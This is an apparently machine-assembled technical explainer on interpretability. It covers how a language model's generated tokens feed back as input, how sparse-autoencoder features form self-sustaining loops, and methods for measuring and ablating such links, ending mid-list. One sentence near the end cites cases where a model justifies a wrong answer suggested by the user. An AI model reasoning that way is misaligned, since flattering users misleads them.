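# Feedback loops between a language model's features through the text it generates

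## How generated text becomes the model's next input

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce an answer, a program runs the network, picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each generated token therefore becomes part of the model's next input. This allows a text-carried loop, in which a state inside the network makes a certain token more likely, and processing that token produces the same state again. The state and the token can keep each other going for many steps.

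Feedback loops through generated text are one possible explanation for behaviour that extends over many tokens, such as a phrase that repeats until the length limit or an assistant that gradually takes on a different character during a long conversation. There are usually others. An instruction in the prompt may influence each token directly, or the model may have learned the behaviour in training and need no feedback to produce it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing fairly exactly what passes from one step of generation to the next.

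### One generation step

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the procedure with the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws "all" and appends it. When the model runs again on the longer text, it gives "the" 0.77 and "your" 0.17. Adding one word that the model itself supplied has more than doubled the probability of "the".

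A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the length of this list as 4,096 for Meta's Llama 3. The lists then go through a fixed number of layers, each of which takes in and outputs one list per token. The numbers at these intermediate stages are called the model's activations.

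A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. In a model that generates text, attention at each position uses only that position and the ones before it. It computes a score for each of them, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to sum the content of those positions. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "as she got some expert opinions on the damage to her home", one attention unit working at "her" puts its weight on "she". The feed-forward network works on each position separately.

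After the last layer, the network uses only the activations at the final position. It converts them into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 to 100,000 entries. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ), with the sum running over all tokens j

Here τ is the temperature, a positive number that the user chooses. Krishnamurthy works through a toy case in which the text is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has three words, with logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The formula gives these probabilities:

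| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Krishnamurthy gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.46 for "cat" at temperatures 0.5 and 2, but these do not follow from the formula. A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, "cat" in the toy case.

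Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the forward computation is deterministic and that the only random step is the program's selection of a token. Two answers to the same prompt therefore differ because different tokens were selected. An early selection has more effect on the answer than a late one, because every later pass takes the selected token as input.

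### What the next step receives

Text is the most obvious route by which a model's earlier computation affects its later computation, but it carries little information. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu et al., 2025) describes how standard generation samples one token, discards the rest of the distribution and passes on only the token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that token carries at most 17 bits of information, whereas the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. This matters in practice for studying loops, because the text may not show an influence inside the model. If something in the model raises a token's probability from 1% to 10%, the program still draws a different token nine times out of ten, and the text shows no trace of the increase.

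Zhuang and colleagues also tested what happens when more gets through. In place of the sampled token's embedding they fed in a weighted average of all embeddings, with weights

w(i) = [H·p(i) + (β + 1 − H)·y(i)] / (β + 1)

where p(i) is the probability of token i, y(i) is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others, H measures the model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a setting. With β = 1 and H = 0.5, a quarter of the weight follows the distribution and three quarters goes to the sampled token. Across four open models and four benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, this did at least as well as standard generation in all sixteen combinations and gained 1.8 percentage points on average. Feeding in the distribution alone did harm: the average score of the model QwQ-32B fell from 72.9 to 61.0. The discarded probabilities evidently hold something useful, if not very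 much, and these models need a definite token to continue from.

Earlier passes also affect later ones through cached activations. To compute attention at a new position, the network needs two lists of numbers from each earlier position in each layer: a key, which it uses for the scores, and a value, which it adds into the sum. Because attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, the keys and values of old tokens stay the same as the text grows. The program can therefore store them as cached activations instead of recomputing them. Krishnamurthy treats these activations as the state of the system, which each sampled token updates deterministically. They let a later pass use intermediate results that don't appear in the text. For example, the activations at the word "the" may contain a guess about the subject of the paragraph.

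In an unaltered model, the tokens completely determine the cache. A fresh copy that receives the same text will compute the same keys and values, apart from rounding. But if somebody changes the activations while the model is generating, the stored keys and values will reflect the change even though the text may not. The cache can also hold information missing from the visible tokens when a text outgrows the context window, the maximum stretch that the model can attend to. Krishnamurthy notes that information from tokens outside the window can survive in the activations of tokens still inside it.

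### Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

Single activations are hard to interpret, since one number may respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, and it can be more or less active at each token. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the activations x at a token as

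x ≈ b + Σ f(i)·d(i)

where b is a constant, d(i) is the direction of feature i and f(i) is its activity, which is zero for most features at most tokens.

They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, to find the directions. Its encoder computes the feature activities from the activations, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the activations from the feature activities. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and total feature activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with a single layer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with up to 34 million features, of which on average fewer than 300 were active at each token. One of these features responds to mentions of the Golden Gate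 Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

A search through an autoencoder's features may miss a loop that exists in the part of the activations the autoencoder failed to capture. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in their largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

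Steering is the usual way to find out what a feature does. The experimenter adds the feature's direction to the activations, removes it, or holds the feature at a chosen level, and sees how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activity, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes, but weaker evidence about how. Steering that stays on for a whole response affects every pass directly. It also affects later passes through the bridge-related words the model has already written, which are now part of its input. Ordinary steering experiments do not separate these two effects.

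A feature can take part in a loop because some tokens activate it and it makes some tokens more likely. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, and raises the probability of more base64 text, so it tends to activate itself at the next token. They also found larger groups of features that behave this way. In deeper models, the features that respond to tokens may be different from the ones that promote them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes output features labelled "say X" because each promotes one particular token. Its method draws a graph of how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt, for example how it completed the acronym of an invented organisation with "DAG". The graph ends at that token, so it does not show what the token activates when the model reads it back.

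### Properties that exist only in the sequence

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(x1, …, xn) = p(x1) · p(x2 | x1) · … · p(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

In the example from Jurafsky and Martin, the probability of continuing with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Each factor comes from a separate forward pass, and the passes are combined only in the product, so a response can have a property that no single pass has.

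After "ha", a model might give another "ha" a probability of 0.9. Each pass produces only the probabilities for the next token. If this continuation probability stays at 0.9, the run will go on for nine more tokens on average, and the chance of at least fifty more is 0.9 to the power of 50, about half a percent. At 0.99, the average is 99 more tokens, and the chance of at least fifty more is about 60%. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so it will fill the page with "ha" as long as "ha" remains the most probable, even at 0.4. The model can do this without any internal representation of a page of "ha", so a search for a feature that means "fill the page" might find nothing.

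The model could also produce the same page because the user asked for five hundred repetitions. It would then read the request on every pass, and might go on writing "ha" even if someone deleted half of those already on the page.

Feeding generated text back in as input also lets a model compute more. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can do only so many operations one after another, however long the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how much it helps to let the model write intermediate tokens before it answers. Without these tokens, and assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory, transformers cannot simulate every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. Little changes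 if the number of intermediate tokens grows with the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the input length, transformers can simulate all finite automata. With a polynomial number, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

Intuitively, the model can use each token as "a kind of recurrent state" by writing down its progress for the next pass to continue from. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Still, the theorem shows that a process spread over many passes can do things that a single pass cannot, so analysts can't assume that every behaviour is visible in one pass.

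### Training on given text and on the model's own text

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, does not include the feedback that generation depends on. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a game devised by Claude Shannon, in which the player guesses the next word of a passage, learns the right answer, and continues from the correct text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) gives the objective as maximising the sum of log p(y(t) | y(1), …, y(t−1)), where every y comes from the training text. Predicting each token from the correct preceding text is usually called teacher forcing. A model that wrongly predicts another "ha" is penalised at that token, but its prediction never becomes input, because the next prediction starts from what the human author wrote. Instruction tuning, which follows, mostly works the same way with example answers.

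Pretraining can still produce loops. Human text contains runs of laughter and long strings of base64, and a model that learns to predict them learns that such tokens follow one another. Bricken and colleagues say that the self-activating features they found interact through the text because of patterns in the data, not because the model learned them so that they would work together.

Reinforcement learning is different because the model trains on text that it wrote itself. Krishnamurthy describes a small open-source example, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat. The model writes several solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a program scores each solution 1 if its final number is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the tokens of the better solutions more likely. Each token depends on the model's own earlier tokens, so a way of writing that helps later forward passes reach the right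 answer can earn reward, even if it looks pointless when written. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features might adapt to one another through the text during such training, though they did not test this in their one-layer model. Unlike a loop left over from pretraining, which may be only a by-product of the data, a loop shaped by reinforcement learning may help the model perform well, so anyone who breaks it should check what else stops working.

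## Finding features that trigger one another through the text

The simplest loop through generated text involves only one feature, such as a base64 feature that activates itself at the next token. Bricken and colleagues also describe loops in which several features activate in turn. They call these groups "finite state automata"-like assemblies, because the model moves from one active feature to another much as an automaton moves between its states. This was the first clear description of features interacting through generated text, and it concerns a very small model, with one layer and 512 neurons in its feed-forward network.

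### Assemblies in a one-layer model

Programmers often write the names of constants in capitals with underscores between the words, as in ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. One feature in the model is active on the capitalised pieces and another on the underscores. Each promotes the tokens that activate the other, so the two alternate until the name ends.

Tamil text produces a similar alternation purely because of how it is tokenized. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually splits a Tamil character into two tokens, a prefix that roughly identifies the block of the character set and a suffix that identifies the character within the block. One feature is active on prefixes and promotes suffixes, and another is active on suffixes and promotes prefixes.

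Chinese is less regular. Many common characters have their own token, while others need a prefix and a suffix. Two features are still enough, because a complete character and a suffix can each be followed by either a complete character or a new prefix. One feature therefore covers complete characters and suffixes, and the other covers prefixes. The assembly contains two loops, since the first feature can either activate itself or activate the prefix feature, which activates the first feature again one token later.

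Bricken and colleagues also found a system of four features for HTML, the markup language of web pages. It typically produces an opening "div" tag, a line break, two tabs and an opening "span" tag. A separate system produces transcripts of Internet Relay Chat, an old chat service, with lines such as a nickname in angle brackets followed by "lol ubuntu ;)". Both systems use angle brackets, but they involve different features for each kind of document.

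Some assemblies run once and stop. In a larger dictionary of features, a series of features seems to reproduce part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which appears in many software licences and probably appeared many times in the model's training data. These features form a chain rather than a loop, as long as the end of the phrase doesn't lead back to its beginning.

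Like the base64 loop, these assemblies come from patterns in the training text, not from training to work together. A loop is therefore normal in a language model and doesn't indicate a fault. A diagnosis depends more on how long the loop tends to run and whether the behaviour stops without it.

The number of features in a loop also depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, so two analysts may report different numbers for the same loop. With a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 many more. Of the three, one responds mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit feature does little to raise the probability of another digit, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The apparent self-activation of the single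 feature in the small dictionary is therefore partly an alternation between the digit and letter features in the larger one.

### Measuring the links

Bricken and colleagues describe their assemblies qualitatively, from the text that activates each feature and the tokens it promotes. Anyone who wants to know how long a loop will last needs numbers. A convenient one is

T(i,j) = Σ P(v | i active) · P(j fires after v), with the sum running over all tokens v

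where "fires" means "becomes active". T(i,j) estimates the chance that feature j is active at the next token, given that feature i is active at this one. The values for all pairs of features form a matrix, and an analyst can fill it in and use it as follows:

1. Collect passages in which feature i is active, and record the model's probability for every possible next token.
2. Append each likely token to the passage, run the model once more, and record which features are active there.
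3. Multiply the two sets of probabilities and add them up to get T(i,j).
4. Look for cycles. A large T(i,i) is a loop of one feature. A path of large entries that leads from i through other features and back to i is a longer loop.
5. Remove i from the activations, let the model generate again, and see whether j fires less often.

Nobody can do this for every pair. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, which make about 10^15 pairs. But fewer than 300 features are active at a typical token, which leaves at most 90,000 pairs per step. It makes sense to start from a passage that shows the behaviour and consider only the features active in it.

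Estimating both halves of the link from the weights alone, without any text, takes less compute and gives a first list of candidates. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, score how strongly each token should activate a feature by comparing the feature's encoder weights with the token's embedding. They then score how strongly the feature promotes each token by multiplying its decoder direction by the weights that turn final activations into logits.

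These scores are not probabilities, and the lists can include irrelevant tokens. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, has an entry for a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B that responds to HTML. Three of the feature's ten most promoted tokens look like the ends of tags, and the other seven are archaic spellings such as "myſelf" and "étoient". These spellings are so unlikely in the middle of a web page that a modest increase in their scores makes no practical difference. Bricken and colleagues met a similar problem when they compared two models trained from different starting points. The activities of two features that respond to abbreviations of a journal's name correlated at 0.98, but their promoted-token scores correlated negatively, because the only token that mattered was the full stop after the abbreviation and the rest was noise. For this reason, the first step above uses the model's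 actual probabilities.

### How long a loop lasts

Consider a loop of one feature with a continuation probability of 0.95, so that T(i,i) = 0.95. If this value stays constant, the average run is

1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 tokens

counting the token that starts it. Long runs are very sensitive to small errors in the estimate. A continuation probability of 0.93 gives an average of 14 tokens and 0.97 gives 33. To know the value to within a standard error of one percentage point, an analyst needs about 475 observations.

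For two features, take an invented version of the capitals and underscores, in which every capitalised piece is a single token:

| Feature active now | Next token | Probability | Feature active next |
|---|---|---|---|
| capitals | _ | 0.60 | underscore |
| capitals | = | 0.25 | neither |
| capitals | ) | 0.15 | neither |
| underscore | MAX | 0.50 | capitals |
| underscore | VALUE | 0.45 | capitals |
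| underscore | 1 | 0.05 | neither |

Adding up the rows gives T(capitals, underscore) = 0.60 and T(underscore, capitals) = 0.95. The loop completes a cycle with probability 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Starting from a capitalised piece, the model therefore produces 1 / (1 − 0.57) = 2.33 such pieces on average. About a third of the names (0.57 squared, or 0.32) have at least three pieces, as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE does. The weaker link, from capitals to underscore, is what mainly limits the length. Raising the probability of capitals after an underscore from 0.95 to 1 would lengthen the average name only to 2.5 pieces.

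For larger loops, the same calculation uses matrices. If each token activates at most one of the features, the entries of (I − T)^−1, where I is the identity matrix, give the average number of visits to each feature. In this example, the averages are 2.33 visits to capitals and 1.40 to the underscore.

Temperature changes these numbers a great deal. Suppose that at every step the model chooses between one token that continues the loop and one that ends it, and that the continuing token's logit is 3 higher. The softmax formula then gives an average run of 1 + exp(3/τ) tokens at temperature τ. Real vocabularies contain many tokens that could end a run, so the table below adds a case with 100 ending tokens, each with a logit 7.6 below the continuing token's. At temperature 1, these 100 tokens together are about as likely as the single ending token.

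| Temperature | Average run, one ending token | Average run, 100 ending tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 404 | about 40,000 |
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 1.4 |

A loop that nobody notices at temperature 1 can therefore fill the whole output at 0.5. But such a change with temperature is not evidence of a loop between features, because the same arithmetic applies to anything with a constant chance of continuing, including a model that continues because of an instruction in the prompt.

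The same formula gives the expected effect of removing a feature. If the feature supplies one unit of the logit gap of 3, removing it lowers the gap to 2 and shortens the average run at temperature 1 from 21 tokens to 8.4. The continuing token is still the most likely one at every step, so greedy decoding would produce the same text.

### Features that respond and features that promote

In a one-layer model, every feature in the feed-forward network both responds to the input and acts almost directly on the output. Larger models divide these roles between layers. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured this division with two scores. Both start from the twenty tokens that a feature's decoder direction favours most, found with the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights directly to that direction.

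The input score is the share of a feature's strongest activating tokens that appear in that list of twenty. For the output score, Arad and colleagues steer the feature strongly while the model continues a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They take the token from the list that then ranks highest and compute

(1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is this quantity with steering minus the same quantity without it. A feature that forces one of its listed tokens into first place with a probability near 1 scores close to 1.

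Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

This division makes sense given what each part of the network does. An early layer's input is mostly information about the tokens themselves, and its output must pass through many more layers before it affects a probability. Near the output, the network has largely determined the next token, and the token it has just processed matters less. A feature there may be active because the model is about to write "hair", regardless of the previous word.

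So large values of T(i,i) should be rare in deep models, at least for features tied to particular tokens. A typical loop would go from a token to an early feature that responds to it, then to a late feature in the same forward pass, and then to the next token. T still covers such a loop if the analyst measures next-token probabilities while the early feature is active, because these reflect everything the later layers do. Predicting the next token from the early feature's own list of favoured tokens would miss the loop.

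That list can also suggest a loop that doesn't exist. One of Arad and colleagues' features, in layer 8, responds to the word "primary", and its favoured tokens are variants of "primary", which together suggest that it would make the model repeat the word for ever. But while its input score is 0.82, its output score is only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered it very strongly, the model wrote "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". The feature represents the word that has just occurred and promotes the word that usually follows it.

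Liu and Deng's results help explain the confusion. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into embeddings and final activations into logits, so a direction that means "the current token is 'primary'" will also look like one that promotes "primary". In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices, the two roles can be told apart. Features whose encoder weights match a coherent set of input tokens are common in the first layers and almost disappear after the first third of the network. More than half of the features in the last layer have decoder directions that promote a coherent set of tokens, while such features are nearly absent in the earliest layers.

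Steering alone can make a model repeat a word, without a feedback loop. Under strong steering of a "hair" feature in layer 22, the model wrote "hair" over and over. But the feature's input score is zero, which means "hair" is not among the tokens that activate it most. The steering stayed on throughout, and pushing the model towards "hair" on every pass is enough to explain the repetition.

### Errors in reading the matrix

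The calculation of run lengths assumes that the model is in one state at a time, but several features are normally active at once. Suppose two features always fire together on base64 tokens, with a continuation probability of 0.95. Each then appears to lead to itself and to the other with probability 0.95 each, so each row of T adds up to 1.9. If the features are treated as separate states, the calculated activity nearly doubles at every token and never ends, although the real run still lasts 20 tokens on average. Merging features that fire together fixes this, as does treating each combination of active features as one state.

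Splitting a concept between features can also hide a loop. Bricken and colleagues' main feature for Arabic script doesn't fire on the Arabic definite article, "al-", but another Arabic feature does. Someone who follows only the main feature will see its activity stop at every "al-", although the text continues in Arabic.

Another problem is that shared context can activate two features without either causing the other. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on the observation that some information in a model's activations, such as the topic, changes little from one token to the next. In a French contract, a feature for French and a feature for legal language may both be active at nearly every token. T will then show a strong link in each direction, even if the legal feature has no influence on whether the next word is French. For a similar reason, *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from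 Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) separates the graph of which features occur together from the graph of which features drive others through the model's computation.

Comparing the model with and without feature i removes most of this error. Run the same passage twice, once unaltered and once with i removed, and compute

D(i,j) = Σ [P(v | i active) − P(v | i removed)] · P(j fires after v)

The differences in square brackets add up to zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the sum is also zero if j fires equally often after every token. In the capitals example, if removing the capitals feature lowers the probability of an underscore from 0.60 to 0.40, D(capitals, underscore) is 0.20. A feature for computer code that is active 90% of the time, whatever the preceding token, has a T of 0.90 and a D of 0.

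The analyst can also test a prediction from D. With the capitals feature removed throughout, a full cycle has a probability of 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, so the average name should shrink from 2.33 pieces to 1.61. If regenerated names are much longer than that, something else must be supporting the loop.

The values of T also change with the context, though this matters least for features tied closely to particular tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that, depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features it examined drew more than half of their total activity from 30 tokens. The next token alone often predicts whether such features will fire, but it can't for others. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 24% of features weren't activated by any single token, and that features in later layers depend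 more on combinations of tokens. Features that depend on combinations need the whole passage in the second step of the procedure, because a list of activating tokens would make them look unconnected.

Averaging a loop's continuation probability over contexts can give badly wrong estimates of run length. Suppose the probability is 0.90 in half of the documents where the loop starts and 0.99 in the other half. The runs last an average of 10 tokens in the first half and 100 in the second, so the overall average is 55. An analyst who averages the probabilities gets 0.945 and predicts about 18 tokens. The continuation probability can also rise within a single run, as it does when a phrase repeats.

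The distribution of run lengths provides a simple check on whether the continuation probability is constant. If it is constant at 0.95, about 36% of runs should last longer than 20 tokens and about 0.6% longer than 100. If far more runs are very long, either the continuation probability rises as a run goes on or the data mix several kinds of context. To tell these apart, the analyst can estimate T separately for the early and late parts of the same runs.

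### Removing a feature and generating again

Computing T shows whether one feature tends to follow another. Ablation, which removes a feature from the activations, tests whether that feature has any effect. For a single step, the analyst can compute D without sampling, because the model returns all its probabilities on every pass and these can be compared with and without the feature. Detecting a fall in T from 0.60 to 0.50 at three standard errors by sampling alone would take about 440 continuations with the feature and 440 without it.

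Measuring effects over several steps requires generating text, and the comparison needs a control because removing any feature disturbs the model a little. Liu and Deng therefore paired each feature they removed with another from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar size. Removing features whose weights pointed to a coherent set of tokens changed the top token's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. A change of 0.8 would be enough to cut an average run of 21 tokens to 10.

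Liu and Deng tested each feature on the text that activated it most, so most features probably have much smaller effects. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features tied to a single word and averaged their effects over all the positions where each was active. Removing such a feature lowered the logit of its word more than removing a control did in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. At least where the feature responds to the word itself, this is close to a direct test of self-activation, because it measures how much the feature promotes another copy of that word. But the average effect was small. In the four sets of autoencoders on the smaller Gemma models for which Cho and colleagues give averages by depth, the logit fell by at most 0.07 in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.04 to 0.26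 in the last quarter. Even a fall of 0.26 would shorten a run of 21 tokens only to about 16.

When an ablation has no effect, the link may still be real, because other features may do the same job. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed 15 features from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, that each responded to a particular person's name. When the model then had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, its preference for the right name fell only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and it still answered correctly 98.4% of the time. Cho and colleagues found that this redundancy also depends on who trained the autoencoder. With LlamaScope, a public collection of autoencoders for Llama models, the rank number of a feature's word at most doubled for 96% to 98% of the features they removed. With another collection, GemmaScope, the figure was 62% to 71% on two of the three models tested and 91%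 on the third. An analyst who finds no effect should remove the whole group of related features at once and, if possible, repeat the test with another autoencoder.

Analysts must also decide how large an effect counts as a link. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) divides the change in the target feature's average activity by its standard deviation and requires a result of at least 2 or at most -2. That threshold applies to features within one forward pass and is probably too strict for links through the text, where the effect must pass through a randomly chosen token. In the capitals example, removing the feature changes the outcome in only one case out of five, yet the average name loses almost a third of its pieces. The predicted change in run length seems a better standard because it measures the behaviour that needs explaining.

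If the analyst removes feature i and keeps generating from the same cache, later passes also use the altered activations at the position where i was removed. Feature j might then fire less often because of the cache rather than the new token. A feature can also stay active for many tokens without any feedback, because attention keeps retrieving the same earlier text.

### Evidence from larger models

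Few researchers have replicated Bricken and colleagues' assemblies, and there seems to be no published map of such links in a model with many layers. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, repeated part of the work on a different one-layer model. In a comment published with the original paper, he confirmed that many features were interpretable but reported nothing on assemblies. The studies of larger models cover only parts of a loop.

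The closest work is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models. It looked for features behind endless repetition by comparing the same token at its first and last occurrence in a repetitive text. In Qwen3 8B, some features rose sharply when the repetition began and stayed high, but remained near zero in ordinary responses. Amplifying these features made normal responses repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in responses prone to it. The features are therefore active in repetitive text and also make repetition more likely, as in a feedback loop.

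That is good evidence for a loop, but the steering that induced repetition was active at every generation step, so some of its effect may have bypassed the text. The same features were also active when a user asked the model to repeat a question, so their activity alone doesn't identify a fault. The comparison also shows a limit of T. The token was the same at both occurrences, so the increase must come from the preceding text, and a matrix that lists only which tokens activate which features would miss this loop.

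*Qwen-Scope* also examined responses that unexpectedly switch to Chinese. Across five models, the input to a feature for Chinese rose gradually over the tokens before the first Chinese one. Subtracting the feature's direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting the direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect. This supports the claim that the feature makes Chinese tokens more likely. Because the rise began before any Chinese appeared, it counts against a loop through Chinese text as the cause of the switch. The first Chinese word might still keep the feature active, but these experiments concern only how the switch begins.

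The order of events is also useful in other cases. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studied answers containing claims not found in the documents supplied to the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, some features fired before the unsupported words, and changing their activity changed what the model wrote. Others fired only on those words or after them, so intervening on them came too late to prevent the error. In a loop, a feature of the second kind cannot have started the behaviour, but it may well help sustain it, because the words that activate it are already in the text when the model chooses the next ones.

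## Testing whether text or cached activations carry a behaviour

A behaviour can last for hundreds of tokens without any feedback loop through the text. A feature that stays active throughout an answer may depend on cached activations from the prompt or from the answer's first few words. In that case, it might have stayed active even if the rest of the answer had been different.

The two routes partly overlap, because earlier words reach a new forward pass only through their cached activations. To test whether the text is enough, an analyst can discard the cache and have a fresh, unaltered copy of the model compute a new one from the same text. If the behaviour continues, the text can carry it, and if it stops, the old cache held something that the text does not supply. When the original model is also unaltered, the two caches are the same, so a test has to change either the text or the cache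 while keeping the other fixed.

### What an attribution graph covers

The graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw for single output tokens, known as attribution graphs, give the most detailed picture of how features influence one another. To draw one, they replace the model's feed-forward networks with a trained substitute made of sparse features. They add a correction for whatever the substitute gets wrong on the prompt, and they keep the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. The direct effect of feature s on feature t is then a simple product:

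A(s,t) = a(s) · w(s,t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s,t) is the combined weight of all direct paths from s to t. The effects on t add up to its total input. The finished graph runs from the tokens of the text, through features at every position, to the output token. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.

Because the graph includes earlier positions, it can show that a token depends on something the model stored many words before. But the graph ends at the output token, so it can't show a loop through the text. If that token had a probability of 54%, the graph helps explain that probability, but not why the program drew that token rather than another. The model's own earlier words appear in the graph as the user's words do, with no link to the features that produced them. To trace a loop once, an analyst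 would need a graph for every token in it and for the likely alternatives. Even then, a feature that strongly affects one token may have little effect on a whole answer.

Keeping attention fixed also hides why the model attends to a particular position. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but it doesn't show that attention went to that position because the word before it was also "Aunt". Repetition depends on this kind of matching, so the graphs poorly explain one of the behaviours where a loop is most likely. By default they also show only active features, so if a list continues because something suppresses the feature that would normally end it, the suppressed feature will be missing.

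Within these limits, the graphs predict the effects of interventions fairly well. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted.

### A plan stored at a line break

Rhymed verse gives a clear example of cached information shaping later text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph for the last word, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

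Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed these features and added one for "green", at one position at a time, and measured the probability of the final word. The intervention changed that probability only when applied at the line break. The words of the second line stayed the same, so the effect must have reached the final word through cached activations.

In a further experiment, the researchers had the model rewrite the whole second line. They added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. The text the model wrote along the way probably contributed to this result too. The graph for the earlier word "like" contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted words that introduce a comparison. Suppressing them led the model to write a phrase suited to "habit" instead. Once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving", few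 words fit except the name of an animal, and a fresh copy of the model might well choose "rabbit" without the plan.

The features at the line break make "rabbit" more likely, but writing "rabbit" can't change activations at a position the model has already processed, so the plan is not a loop. A rhyme scheme that lasts for a whole poem could still come from a new plan at each line break, and someone who looked only at the text might mistake this for feedback. Checking for planned words at every line break would distinguish repeated planning from feedback, at least where the plan is visible. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features missed some plans. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases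 from these successes.

Other models also seem to plan the way Haiku does. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and describes planning circuits similar to Haiku's. It also cites cases in which a model justifies a wrong answer that the user suggested. The suggested answer must influence the reasoning before the model states it as a conclusion. But every later pass can attend to the suggestion in the prompt, so these cases are weaker evidence for a stored plan than the experiments at the line break.

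### Why models store information for later tokens

Pretraining never feeds a model's own predictions back to it, but it does train the cache. An error in predicting a late token depends partly on the keys and values of earlier tokens, so training adjusts those earlier activations too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divide the training signal for a feature at a given position into three parts:

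- The direct part comes from predicting the very next token.
- The pre-cached part comes from predicting later tokens that attend to this position.
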